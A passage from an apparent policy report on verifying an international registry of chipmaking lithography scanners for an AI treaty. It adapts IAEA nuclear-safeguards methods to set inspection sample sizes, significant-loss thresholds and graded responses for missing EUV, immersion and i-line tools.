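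The chance of success that the inspectorate demands also matters. The IAEA commonly uses three levels, which it calls low (20 percent), medium (50 percent) and high (90 percent).

| Chance of finding at least one missing machine | EUV: 314 tools, threshold 1 | i-line: 2,000 tools, threshold 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63 | 23 |
| 50% | 157 | 69 |
| 90% | 283 | 218 |
| 95% | 299 | 279 |

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a gap when they reach it. If they recognise a dummy only 80 percent of the time, then for the i-line tools they can compensate by checking about 350 machines instead of 280. But even visiting all 314 EUV machines would give them only an 80 percent chance of finding a single missing one, so when one machine is enough to matter, improving the checks helps more than enlarging the sample.

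The formula also assumes that inspectors choose machines individually from the whole list, which would require a lot of travel. Suppose that the 2,000 i-line tools are in 100 plants with 20 tools each. A random draw of 280 serial numbers would send inspectors to about 95 plants. They could check the same number of machines by inspecting every tool at 14 plants. If one tool is missing from each of 20 plants, those 14 visits have about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one missing tool. If all 20 are missing from one plant, the chance falls to 14 percent. A state that knew the inspectors' method would therefore take all the machines from one plant. Inspectors could avoid much of the travel by checking the randomly drawn machines by video, and could then choose which plants to visit.

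### Which nuclear rules still work

Comparing the records with a physical count carries over almost unchanged, as does basing the threshold on the harm that missing items could do. That threshold determines whether inspectors visit nearly every machine or one in seven. Time limits also carry over, because a missing scanner cannot add to anyone's computing power until someone has installed it and run wafers through it. The inspectorate can use that delay to work out how soon it needs to notice that a scanner is missing.

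Sigma-MUF, the allowance for measurement error, does not apply to machines that can be counted. An allowance for clerical errors cannot replace it, because inspectors cannot tell from the number of gaps in a sample whether owners failed to report changes or a state diverted machines. Suppose 1 percent of the entries in the i-line registry are for machines that their owners honestly scrapped or sold but never reported. Inspectors who check 280 tools should then expect to find about three empty bays. They should also expect about three if the records are perfect and a state has diverted 20 machines.

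The inspectorate could ignore up to three gaps as normal error, but a state could then divert machines within that allowance. It would be better to investigate each gap separately, which is easier than with plutonium because a missing scanner has a serial number, a last owner and perhaps a last service visit. The threshold of 20 determines how many machines inspectors check, but it doesn't excuse smaller losses.

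Investigating every gap involving i-line tools will be tedious and will not always succeed. Millstone had only two rods to account for, but nobody noticed the error in its records for 20 years. Frequent checks would help, because the people who moved a machine would be more likely to remember where it went.

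## How many missing machines should count as significant?

The sample sizes in the last section rested on two assumed thresholds, one missing EUV tool and 20 missing i-line tools. No published proposal says how many scanners a state could lose before the loss matters. The IAEA's significant quantity (SQ) offers a model, because it starts from what someone could make with the missing material. By analogy, the significant number for a class of scanner is the fewest missing tools with which someone might make a treaty-relevant amount of AI computing power:

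significant number = computing power that matters / computing power one tool could add before detection

Fractions round up to the next whole scanner, so the answer is never below one. Both terms are in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic.

### How much computing power matters

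The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues provides the numerator. It would require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. It would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10^23. Scher and colleagues call these numbers their best guesses.

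The cluster limit and the training ban fit together. In 8-bit arithmetic an H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second, and a well-run training job might use half of that:

16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second

At that rate, 16 chips reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, so a cluster just within the limit would need two years to complete a banned run.

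To finish sooner, a state would need more chips. The banned run takes about 11,700 chip-days, so 390 chips could finish it in 30 days and about 1,700 could finish it in a week. For a registry, 390 is a more useful figure than 16 because a state with that many chips could complete a violation within a month. It is still a small number, equal to about 24 of the largest clusters that the draft would leave unmonitored. With the distributed training that Scher and Thiergart warn about, those chips might be in different buildings.

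The figure could fall or rise. Scher and colleagues report that the operations needed for a given level of AI capability have historically fallen by a factor of three each year. If the ban's limit fell at the same rate, 390 chips would become 130 after one year and 14 after three. Negotiators might instead choose a looser limit, such as 10^26 operations, which 39,000 chips would take a month to reach.

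### What one EUV tool could make

The bottom of the fraction depends on how fast a scanner works, how often it is running, how many times each wafer passes through it and how many good chips each wafer yields. A first estimate for an EUV tool uses 160 wafers an hour, 80 percent availability, 15 EUV exposures per wafer and 30 good chips per wafer:

- exposures in a 30-day month: 160 × 720 hours × 0.8 = 92,160
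- finished wafers: 92,160 / 15 = about 6,100
- good chips: 6,144 × 30 = about 184,000

The speed is ASML's rating for an earlier model. The company told investors that its newer one had raised the rate to 220 wafers per hour, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. The yield of 30 good chips per wafer is deliberately modest. A scanner prints patches of up to 26 by 33 millimetres, and the H100's processor nearly fills one. About 60 such patches fit on a wafer, so the estimate assumes that half the chips fail.

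At this yield, 390 chips need 13 wafers. Those wafers need 195 exposures, which take the scanner about an hour and a half. In a month, the scanner could print the required chips about 470 times.

Working scanners are slower than their ratings. In a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave more practical figures of 75 wafers an hour, 90 percent availability and 20 EUV exposures for a wafer of the "3 nm" generation. One reason for the gap is the dose, the amount of light energy that reaches the wafer, which SemiAnalysis lists as a factor in throughput. With Patel's figures, one tool could finish 2,430 wafers a month. At 30 chips per wafer, that is about 73,000 chips, still 187 times the 390 needed.

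A second method also puts one tool's output well above the threshold. Patel estimates that chips for a one-gigawatt data centre take about 2 million EUV exposures, or three and a half tools working for a year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a gigawatt supports about a million. One tool would then add about 290,000 H100-equivalents a year, or 24,000 a month. This is a third of the previous estimate, partly because Patel includes the exposures needed for memory chips. It is probably too low, because a gigawatt of the newer chips he describes does more computing than a gigawatt of H100s. Even this estimate is about 60 times the threshold.

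A clandestine crew would get less out of an EUV scanner than TSMC does. But even if it processed only 10 wafers an hour, ran the machine half the time, and got three good chips from each wafer, it would still make 540 chips a month, assuming 20 exposures per wafer. The significant number of missing EUV tools is therefore one, and no plausible correction to the scanner's speed or yield would change that.

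The phrase "before detection" needs care because a stolen scanner produces nothing at first. Patel says ASML takes each EUV tool apart, flies it to the customer in pieces, and then spends many months reassembling and testing it. The first wafers then take months to finish. Inspectors who counted often enough might discover the loss before the first chip appeared, which would make the denominator zero. But the inspectorate needs the significant number to decide how often to count, so it cannot assume a counting frequency when calculating that number. A simple solution is to fix the production period by convention, and the calculations here use one month from the first finished wafers.

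### What one immersion tool could make

Immersion tools are faster than EUV tools but need more exposures to make the same chip. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute put the speed of the models Chinese plants mostly buy at 275 to 330 wafers an hour. They count more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7 nm chip, about a dozen of which must be done two or four times if the plant has no EUV tools. At 275 wafers an hour and 80 percent availability, one immersion tool makes 158,400 exposures a month.

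How many wafers that represents depends on the holder's other scanners. If older machines print the coarse layers, the immersion tool prints only the 12 critical ones. At four exposures each, that makes 48 exposures per wafer, and the tool can process 3,300 wafers a month. If the immersion tool has to print every layer, each wafer needs 80 exposures plus three extra for each critical layer, or 116 in all, and output falls to about 1,370 wafers a month. In the first case, 90 tools would process about 3.6 million wafers a year, which agrees with Fedasiuk and Torres's estimate that about 90 such tools could sustain several million wafers.

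The chips are also weaker than an H100. Patel puts NVIDIA's A100, a 7 nm chip, at 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 0.32 of an H100. With 30 good chips per wafer, the tool that shares its work would add about 31,200 H100-equivalents a month. A lower yield is appropriate for the tool working alone. SMIC's 20 percent yield at 5 nm would leave 12 good chips out of 60 per wafer, giving about 5,170 H100-equivalents a month, or 13 times the 390 needed.

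This comparison overstates the older design's performance. The figure of 390 assumes 8-bit training, which the A100 does not support, so a state would need twice as many A100s and the margin would fall from 13 to between six and seven. Patel adds that comparing raw operations understates the advantage of newer chips, because large models run on hundreds of chips at once and older systems move data between them more slowly. Even after a further fivefold loss, one immersion tool would still be just enough. One missing tool is therefore significant here too, although the margin is much thinner than for EUV.

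### How the answer moves

The table shows the significant number of missing machines for four amounts of computing power, measured in H100-equivalents. The first, 390, could complete a banned run in a month. The second, 10,000, is about the size above which satellites reliably detect a data centre, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The third is 100,000, and Scher and colleagues regard data centres with more than that as hard to hide. The fourth, a million, corresponds to about a gigawatt.

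| Tool and assumptions | H100-equivalents a month | 390 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, rated speed | 184,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| EUV, Patel's practical figures | 73,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Immersion, other scanners print coarse layers | 31,200 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 33 |
| Immersion alone, 20 percent yield | 5,170 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 194 |
| i-line | no usable figure | – | – | – | – |

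The i-line row is empty because an i-line tool cannot print an AI chip's fine layers at any speed, so its threshold needs a different basis.

For the other classes, the number of missing machines that counts as significant depends far more on the treaty limit than on the engineering. The most and least productive cases in the table differ by a factor of about 36, yet they give the same number at a limit of 390, so disagreements over wafers per hour don't affect the result there. If negotiators loosened the training ban by raising the limit to 100,000, the number for a lone immersion tool would rise from one to 20.

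The length of the production period matters in the same way. If inspectors allowed a year of production instead of a month, each output in the table would be 12 times larger, and the significant number of missing immersion tools would fall from 20 to two. This is a reason to count tools frequently if a treaty adopts a loose limit. Under the draft's strict limit, the number is already one and cannot go lower.

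### A scanner alone makes nothing

All these calculations include work that the scanner cannot do by itself. Patel describes thousands of process steps for an advanced wafer and estimates that lithography accounts for about 30 percent of the cost of an advanced logic chip. EUV prints 20 of the about 70 patterned layers on a 3 nm wafer, so the lithography also requires other scanners. The holder needs masks and the rest of a chip plant as well. Fedasiuk and Torres treat memory and packaging as bottlenecks separate from logic chips.

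Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that plants able to make frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to hold for the coming years. Three companies make almost all high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins it to the processor. If they are right, a missing EUV tool in a country with no chip industry would produce far fewer than 73,000 chips a month, and may produce none for years.

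The IAEA answers the equivalent objection by assuming, in its conversion times, that the other facilities already exist. A registry could likewise assume that every missing scanner has a complete plant ready to use it. This assumption is harder to defend for chips than for plutonium, because Koopmanschap and Barten rule out a secret frontier chip plant for now.

A missing scanner could be hidden in a declared plant rather than a secret one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists three ways to make AI chips covertly: under-reporting the output of declared machines, running undeclared machines inside declared plants, and building undeclared plants. In the second case, the etching tools, clean rooms and trained staff are already there, and the scanner might be behind a partition in a building that inspectors visit. The paper proposes checking plants against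 their design information to find hidden rooms, and watching for undeclared purchases of materials.

Quantity also affects this objection, which is weak when the treaty limit is a few hundred chips and strong when it is a million. Thirteen wafers would be easy to lose in a plant that processes 10,000 a month. If we scale down Patel's figures for a gigawatt, the memory for 390 H100-equivalents would take roughly 70 wafers. A state could plausibly divert that many from a legitimate supply, or buy them before joining the treaty. A million H100-equivalents would take about 170,000 memory wafers, too many to pass off as scrap.

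A state with a declared plant that wanted only 390 chips could get them without a missing scanner, by under-reporting the output of its declared ones. The production monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose, which also covers memory, would have to catch this. A missing scanner matters because it adds capacity that a state could use outside those checks month after month. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret plants to become feasible as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, and for that reason suggest tracking manufacturing equipment as well as chips. They also expect inspections to fail against hidden data centres before they fail against hidden chip plants.

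### One number for every state, or different numbers?

A registry could instead set the threshold according to each state's chipmaking ability. One missing immersion tool would be significant in a country with advanced chip plants, while a country without such plants might lose several before the inspectorate treated the loss as serious.

The IAEA has moved some way in this direction. Between 1988 and 1995 it developed its Safeguards Criteria, which set the frequency and intensity of inspections by type of facility and by type and quantity of material. The criteria applied the same worst-case assumption to every state. After discovering undeclared nuclear activities in some states, the agency began to look at each state as a whole, which became known as the state-level concept. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes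 the change. By then the agency had an approach tailored to each of 53 states.

To design one for a state with a comprehensive agreement, analysts map the technically plausible routes by which that state could acquire weapon-usable material. In the document's example, a state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor might divert uranium from the plant, secretly make it into targets, irradiate them in the reactor and extract the plutonium at a hidden site. The IAEA sets and prioritises an objective for detecting each step, then chooses the inspections and other checks that address it. The analysis involves no judgement about whether the state intends to take such a route.

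Analysts may also consider six factors and no others: the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about the state; the state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities; the quality of its own accounting system; the measures the agency can practically use there; the state's cooperation; and the agency's past experience with it.

Several governments questioned the idea at the Board of Governors in September 2013, and the IAEA held six technical meetings with member states the following year. In its document, the agency repeatedly promises to treat states consistently and without discrimination. It says it will use the same process for all states with the same type of agreement and does not aim to shift inspections from one group of states to another. These assurances respond to a reasonable complaint. Judging how well a government has cooperated is partly a matter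 of opinion, unlike measuring the size of a reactor, and a government that receives more inspections than its neighbour may suspect that politics influenced the judgment. The IAEA argues that equal treatment means applying the same method, even if the resulting inspections differ.

The IAEA uses the same significant quantity (SQ) for every state. Its glossary defines an acquisition path as a series of steps towards one SQ, whichever state takes them. The agency does tailor how hard and how often inspectors look for each step. A scanner registry would do well to follow this approach, setting one significant number for each class of scanner across all states and varying the inspection schedule by state.

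Another practical reason to keep the number uniform is that scanners can be moved between countries. A machine that vanishes in a country with no chip plants may be headed for a country that has several. If the registry allowed a country without chip plants to lose four immersion tools before anyone reacted, smugglers would buy their machines there.

A tailored schedule would still save effort. In a country with no chip plant, inspectors could concentrate on exports and dealers' warehouses, since a machine would have to leave the country to be useful. In a country with advanced plants, they would look for hidden rooms and compare purchases of materials with declared output. Countries with advanced plants would receive more inspections. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the most inspected countries would include the United States and China, each of which could veto the technical body's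 decisions through the Executive Council. By contrast, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept nuclear inspections only at selected sites. Smaller states might therefore have less reason to complain about a scanner registry, but the inspectorate would depend on the approval of the two governments it inspected most.

### Adding up small losses

A threshold gives a state an incentive to keep its losses just below it. If 20 missing i-line tools count as significant, a state could lose 15 this year and 15 next year. It could also spread its losses over several classes so that no class reached its threshold. The IAEA faces the same problem with protracted diversion of nuclear material.

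A registry could keep a running total for each state, with every unexplained loss counting as a fraction of the significant number for its class:

total = sum over all classes of (missing tools / significant number)

When the total reaches one, the inspectorate responds as it would to a significant loss in a single class. One missing EUV tool is enough to bring the total to one, as is one missing immersion tool under the draft's strict limit. The total is useful for classes with higher thresholds.

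Suppose that a looser treaty sets the significant number at four for immersion tools, ten for dry tools at 248 nm and 20 for i-line tools. These are invented figures, apart from the first, which comes from the table. A state then reports the following losses and cannot explain them:

| Year | Unexplained losses | Fraction added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 immersion, 5 i-line | 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.50 |
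| 2 | 3 dry | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 4 i-line | 0.20 | 1.00 |

In the third year, one immersion tool is missing against a threshold of four, three dry tools against a threshold of ten, and nine i-line tools against a threshold of 20. Each class is below half its threshold, but the three fractions (0.25, 0.30 and 0.45) add up to one.

Simple addition treats the classes as substitutes, but in a chip plant they complement each other. One immersion tool, a few dry tools and several i-line tools could together print every layer of a 7 nm chip, which nine i-line tools could not do. The inspectorate should therefore consider the combination of missing tools as well as the sum, and might respond to a complete set of scanners before the sum reaches one.

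It is harder to decide how long a loss should stay in the total. A scanner can work for decades, and a machine that vanished four years ago may still be printing chips. If the total were reset every January, a state could divert a few machines each year without reaching the threshold. It would be safer to count each loss until someone finds the machine or shows that it no longer works. But honest mistakes would accumulate too, as they did over 25 years at Japan's Tokai plant. If 1 percent of the entries for a country's 2,000 i-line tools were out of date, that country would reach a threshold of 20 without having diverted anything.

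A country with only 100 i-line tools and equally careless owners would have one gap. Scaling the threshold to the size of the stock would remove this unfairness, but it would also let the countries with the most machines hide the most, and 20 diverted scanners are just as useful whether they come from a large stock or a small one. It would be better to keep the threshold fixed and take a closer look at the records and the plants when the total reaches it. A large country would face more of these reviews, but it could reduce them by making its owners report scrapped machines promptly.

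National totals would also miss losses that someone had split among countries. A dealer with warehouses in five countries could lose four i-line tools in each, and every national total would be only 0.2. The registry already records owners and serial numbers, so it could calculate the same total for each company and dealer with little extra work.

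## Why treat one missing EUV tool differently from one missing i-line tool?

If the significant number for i-line tools is 20, one missing EUV tool adds as much to a state's running total as 20 missing i-line tools. That ratio reflects only the harm a missing machine could do, not the likelihood that somebody diverted it, which also differs between the classes.

### How the two machines differ

The finest lines an i-line tool can print are about 14 times as wide as an EUV tool's, so it can print only the coarse layers of an AI chip or parts of its packaging. A state with an EUV tool but no i-line tools could print those coarse layers on some other scanner, but a state without an EUV tool could not print the fine layers with any number of i-line tools.

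An i-line tool is also much easier to replace. ASML is the only company that makes EUV tools, and the Netherlands has blocked their sale to China since 2019. Canon, Nikon and ASML have all made i-line tools, and older scanners are sold on websites such as Alibaba Auction, one source of parts for China's EUV prototype according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. Someone who can buy a machine openly has little reason to divert one. A registry would weaken this argument by recording the purchase, since someone building a secret plant would want machines that can't be traced to them.

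EUV machines are also harder to move. Gore-Langton reports that ASML describes them as roughly the size of a school bus and about 180 tonnes. At 20 tonnes a load, moving one would take at least nine lorries. That would slow a thief but not prevent the theft, since ASML itself delivers the machines in pieces. An i-line stepper weighs far less, and one lorry can usually carry it. That makes it easier to steal, but also easier for a plant to sell one and forget to report it.

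EUV machines also need constant servicing. ASML argues that nobody could move one, let alone run it, without the company knowing. The company was responding to an accusation and had an interest in sounding certain, but a missed service visit would be an early warning. That warning would not exist for the 26 retired EUV machines, which nobody needs to service, and it would not be reliable for i-line tools, which can often run without the maker's help.

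Nobody seems to have published figures on how often EUV or i-line scanners go missing for innocent reasons. ASML's chief executive says the company knows where every EUV machine is and how it is running, according to 凤凰网. If he is right, clerical gaps in an EUV registry should be rare and short. I-line tools have had decades to pass through dealers and bankrupt factories, so their records are probably much worse.

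### What a gap probably means

Invented numbers can show how much the quality of the records matters. Suppose that a registry lists 3,000 i-line tools. Each year, 30 of them seem to be missing because of clerical mistakes, and states divert 0.1 on average, or one every ten years. The registry also lists 314 EUV tools, with 0.3 clerical gaps and 0.02 diversions a year. The chance that any one gap is a diversion is then:

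- i-line: 0.1 / (30 + 0.1) = 0.3 percent
- EUV: 0.02 / (0.3 + 0.02) = 6 percent

In this example, a missing EUV tool is about 19 times as likely as a missing i-line tool to have been diverted. The main reason is that clerical mistakes affect EUV tools one-tenth as often. Diversion itself is only about twice as likely for an EUV tool.

The next step is to multiply by the harm. One simple measure of harm is the fraction of a significant number that each machine represents, which is 1 for an EUV tool and 1/20 for an i-line tool. The 20 is still an assumption. The expected harm from one gap is 0.0625 × 1 = 0.0625 for EUV and 0.0033 × 0.05 = 0.00017 for i-line. On these numbers, one missing EUV tool deserves as much attention as about 375 missing i-line tools.

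That ratio is far too precise, since nobody has measured the numbers behind it, but large errors in them would not reverse it. If only one in ten states that diverted an EUV tool could get it running without ASML's engineers, the EUV figure would fall to 0.006, still nearly 40 times the i-line figure. And if one i-line tool could do as much harm as one EUV tool, the EUV gap would still deserve 19 times as much attention, because it is much less likely to be a mistake.

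The two classes are closer in total expected harm than in expected harm per gap. States divert five times as many i-line tools as EUV tools in this example, so the i-line class accounts for 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 units of expected harm a year, against 0.02 for EUV. A quarter of the EUV figure is too much to ignore. But the inspectorate would have to spread its effort over 30 i-line gaps a year, or one every 12 days, while an EUV gap would appear about once in three years. It could send a team for every EUV gap. If it did the same for i-line tools, it would send about 300 teams for each diversion, and its staff might come to disregard the alarms, as the operators at THORP disregarded their faulty level gauge.

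### How regulators grade lost radioactive sources

The rules for lost radioactive sources are the closest working precedent for a graded scanner registry. Hospitals and factories use these sealed, numbered objects and sometimes lose them. The sources range from nearly harmless to capable of killing a person within minutes.

The IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*, a 2005 safety guide, ranks sources by the ratio A/D. A is the source's activity, a measure of how much radiation it gives off. D is the activity at which a source of that substance could cause severe injury if uncontrolled. For cobalt-60, D is 0.03 terabecquerels (TBq). The activity of a typical cobalt source for cancer treatment is about 150 TBq, so its ratio is about 5,000, which puts it in the most dangerous category.

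| Category | A/D | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Sterilisation plants, cancer-treatment machines |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Industrial radiography |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | Gauges for oil wells, stronger factory gauges |
| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Bone-density scanners, static eliminators |
| 5 | Below 0.01 | X-ray fluorescence devices |

Dividing a scanner's monthly output by the 390 H100-equivalents needed for a banned training run gives a similar ratio, about 187 for an EUV tool at Patel's practical speed and between 13 and 80 for an immersion tool. On the IAEA's scale, both would be in category 2.

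Besides the ratio, the IAEA considers how people use a source, what shields it, and what accidents have happened with similar ones. A typical strontium generator, which turns the heat of a radioactive source into electricity, has a ratio of 740. That would put it in category 2, but the IAEA's guide recommends category 1. The IAEA acknowledges that such adjustments are "necessarily subjective" and that the boundaries between categories also rest largely on international consensus. It advises against subdividing the five categories because that would suggest more precision than the method has. A scanner registry has even less data behind it, so three or four classes would probably be enough.

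The guide also adds up the ratios of sources that are close together, for example in one storeroom, so several weak sources can move into a higher category as a group. The running total would treat missing scanners similarly. But an inspectorate would have to guess whether the scanners had ended up in the same place, whereas a regulator knows the sources are together.

The guide lets each country decide whether to list the weakest radioactive sources. The IAEA's code of conduct asks countries to register at least categories 1 and 2. Negotiators could likewise leave the listing of i-line tools up to each country and avoid thousands of declarations, but inspectors would then have no record to help them notice that a large number had disappeared.

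### Reporting at once or within 30 days

American law sets a shorter deadline for reporting larger losses of radioactive material. *Reports of theft or loss of licensed material*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets the thresholds as multiples of a quantity listed for each radioactive substance. A company that loses at least 1,000 times the listed quantity must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission immediately if members of the public could be exposed to the radiation. A company that loses more than ten times the quantity has 30 days to call, and must do so only if the material is still missing. It must then send a written report within another 30 days, including what probably happened to the material.

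Missing shipments have tighter deadlines. Under eCFR's *Reporting of events*, a company has one hour to tell the NRC and the local police that a category 1 shipment is missing. For category 2, it has four hours and must tell only the NRC, but must call again if it has not found and secured the material after 24 hours. The strictest rule, in eCFR's *Reports of loss or theft or attempted theft or unauthorized production*, covers materials that could go into a bomb. A company licensed to hold even one gram of plutonium must report any loss within an hour. One gram is 1/8,000 of a significant quantity, so the duty to report begins far below the amount that would matter for a weapon. A scanner registry could similarly ask owners to report every loss of an EUV or immersion tool, whatever the significant number is.

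The 30-day rule saves the NRC some calls and gives owners time to find what they have misplaced, so the losses that remain are more suspicious. If owners could explain nine out of ten clerical gaps within 30 days but none of the diversions, three clerical gaps and 0.1 diversions would remain each year for i-line tools. The chance that an unexplained gap is a diversion would rise from 0.3 to 3 percent for i-line tools and from 6 to 40 percent for EUV tools. The real increase would be smaller, because a state that had diverted a machine would offer a false explanation, and some of these would be accepted.

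This makes waiting attractive for i-line tools, but for EUV tools the same 30 days would give a state time to get the machine out of the country. The American rules require speed because a lost source can injure someone on the day it disappears. A stolen scanner takes many months to reassemble, so the reason for hurrying is instead that it is easiest to trace while it is still in crates and lorry drivers and gate guards remember it.

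American regulators also try to prevent clerical gaps. Companies must report each transfer of a nationally tracked source, including its serial number, by the end of the next business day, and correct any mistake within five business days of discovering it. Every January they check their inventory against the national database and confirm that the two match. If a similar routine halved clerical gaps for i-line tools, inspectors would have about half as many gaps to investigate, and each would be about twice as likely to be a diversion.

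### Where immersion tools belong

Immersion tools fall between the other two classes on most of the five points. They can print an AI chip's fine layers, though with more exposures than EUV tools need. ASML makes about 90 percent of them, so its ledger covers most but not all of the machines. Fedasiuk and Torres explain that the tools also need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides. A stolen machine might run for half a year before it needed servicing.

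Records of immersion tools are worse than those of EUV tools. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) reports an analysis by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, which counted about 343 immersion tools delivered to China since 2012. Nearly 300 are more capable models, but it is unclear how many of those still run. The estimates of recent purchases also can't be checked against ASML's published figures. A registry would start with owners' declarations, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a declaration of 330 machines was honest.

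ASML's share will probably fall, because China has begun mass-producing its own immersion tools (Potkin, Reuters, July 2026, *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*). The planned output is about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. That is small beside ASML's capacity of about 130 a year, but the inspectorate would also need the new maker's sales and service records to calculate how many immersion tools should exist.

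For immersion tools, the example can assume 1,400 machines, four clerical gaps and 0.08 diversions a year. The number of machines is the rough worldwide estimate, and the other two figures are again invented. Under the strict limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the significant number is one.

| Class | Clerical gaps a year | Diversions a year | Chance that a gap is a diversion | Significant number | Expected harm per gap |
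|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 0.3 | 0.02 | 6% | 1 | 0.063 |
| Immersion DUV | 4 | 0.08 | 2% | 1 | 0.020 |
| i-line | 30 | 0.1 | 0.3% | 20 | 0.00017 |

A missing immersion tool deserves about a third as much attention as a missing EUV tool and more than 100 times as much as a missing i-line tool. These ratios depend on the treaty limit. If a looser limit raised the significant number for immersion tools to 20, the expected harm per gap would fall to 0.001, and immersion tools would be closer in priority to i-line tools.

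### The case for one rule

One argument for applying the same rule to every class of tool is that a few missing i-line tools could be the first sign of a hidden chip plant. Such a plant needs scanners for its coarse layers, and its builder might collect cheap i-line machines before trying to get anything better. Under a lenient rule, inspectors would dismiss those missing tools as paperwork errors.

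A plant needs only 13 wafers to make 390 H100-equivalents on an EUV tool. If each wafer has 20 coarse layers, that is 260 exposures, which an i-line tool handling 50 wafers an hour would finish in a little over five hours. A small secret plant therefore needs only one i-line tool, and a threshold of 20 missing i-line tools would never reveal it. It may not need even that one, because an immersion tool can also print the coarse layers, so inspectors who watched for missing i-line tools could still overlook the plant.

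A better sign is the same owner or dealer missing both an i-line tool and a more advanced one. Suppose that 100 companies each own an equal share of the i-line and immersion tools. With the clerical error rates above, each company would average 0.3 i-line gaps and 0.04 immersion gaps a year, and about one company a year would have both by chance alone. The inspectorate could investigate that company thoroughly, but it could not do the same for all 30 i-line gaps. So the rule for i-line tools can be lenient unless the same owner or dealer is also missing a more advanced machine. This would not catch a state that took its machines from unconnected owners, so inspectors would have to look for that pattern in the national totals.

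Treating missing i-line tools as less urgent would give a state a reason to register an immersion tool as an i-line tool and then hide it. Classes based on wavelength and aperture, which Fedasiuk and Torres want for export controls, would not be enough to prevent this, because inspectors can't measure a missing machine. Inspectors would need to confirm each machine's class when it entered the registry, using the manufacturer's records and, for a sample of machines, a test exposure. An owner who later wanted to move a machine to a more lenient class would have to let inspectors examine it first. If a missing machine's records left any doubt about its class, the inspectorate should assume the strictest class consistent with them.

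By the same rule, the retired EUV machines would stay in the EUV class, because their mirrors or light sources could be used in another machine.

The political objection is harder to answer. Whoever decides a machine's class can use that decision to favour a friendly government, whereas one rule for every machine would leave nothing to negotiate after a loss. The IAEA's guide shows that some of these classification decisions rest on judgement.

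The choice of which classes to treat as urgent is political because the tools are unevenly distributed. None of the 314 working EUV tools is in mainland China, according to the list that ASML gave the American government. China has perhaps a quarter of the world's immersion tools, if the estimates of 343 in China and 1,400 worldwide are about right. A strict rule for EUV alone would apply only to plants outside mainland China, while one for immersion tools would fall heavily on Chinese plants. Each side would have a reason to argue that the other's machines were the dangerous ones. Treating both classes as urgent would at least divide the burden, and the estimates of output give a technical reason to do so.

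A single rule would also probably not be applied uniformly for long. If it required a full investigation of every gap, the inspectorate in the example would face about 34 a year and might have staff for ten. Somebody would have to choose which ones to drop, and that choice would be easier to influence than a published table because nobody outside would see it. If the rule were mild enough to apply to every i-line tool, it would be too slow for a missing EUV tool. A table agreed by the parties before any machine went missing would leave officials less to decide, though they would still argue over its boundaries.

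### A first response for each class

No treaty or published proposal contains a table like the one below. Its deadlines and numbers are suggestions, based on the draft's strict limit and the assumed threshold of 20 for i-line tools. "Missing" means that the owner or an inspector has looked for the machine at its registered site and not found it. The i-line counts include only losses still unexplained after 30 days. The table leaves out dry DUV tools, whose place would depend on a separate estimate of what they could contribute.

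| Class | Number missing | Owner must report | Inspectorate's first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, working or retired | 1 | Within 24 hours | Ask ASML for its records the same day; send inspectors within a week |
| Immersion DUV | 1 | Within 3 days | Check shipping and service records; send inspectors within two weeks if the gap remains |
| Immersion DUV | 2 or more in one country | Within 24 hours | Same as for one EUV tool |
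| i-line | 1–4 in one country | Within 30 days, if still missing | Write to the owner and the last known dealer |
| i-line | 5–19 in one country, or 3 from one owner or dealer | Within 30 days, if still missing | Check the owners' other machines by video; visit some of the sites |
| i-line | 20 or more in one country | Within 3 days for any further loss | Same as for one immersion tool |
| i-line | Any number, if the same owner or dealer has also lost an immersion or EUV tool | Within 24 hours | Same as for one EUV tool |
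| Class in doubt | 1 | By the deadline for the strictest possible class | Same as for the strictest possible class |

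## What happens first when a machine cannot be found?

Inspectors would visit the site of a missing EUV tool within a week, but much of the early work on any missing machine is clerical. Someone has to recount the scanners, compare the plant's records with records kept elsewhere, and question the government. If these steps don't resolve the case, the inspectorate can ask for a special inspection. Each stage needs a deadline based on how soon a stolen scanner could be printing chips. The sequence below is worked out by analogy with nuclear, chemical and export-control practice.

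### Recounting on the first day

The inspector who finds the empty bay should read the serial number of every scanner in the plant before leaving, including those in storerooms, repair areas and crates. At five minutes a machine, 40 scanners take a little over three hours. If staff have moved the missing machine to another bay, the inspector will find it during this recount. The inspector may also find an unlisted scanner, which could be the missing one with a new data plate. The number on the main lens would show whether it is.

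Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors of AI chips to take photographs stamped with the time and place, and to file them with copies of the inventory records. When a scanner is missing, the photographs would show the floor bolts and the cut ends of the pipes. If the cuts look fresh, the manager's story about a dealer who came in the spring is probably false.

### The state's own report

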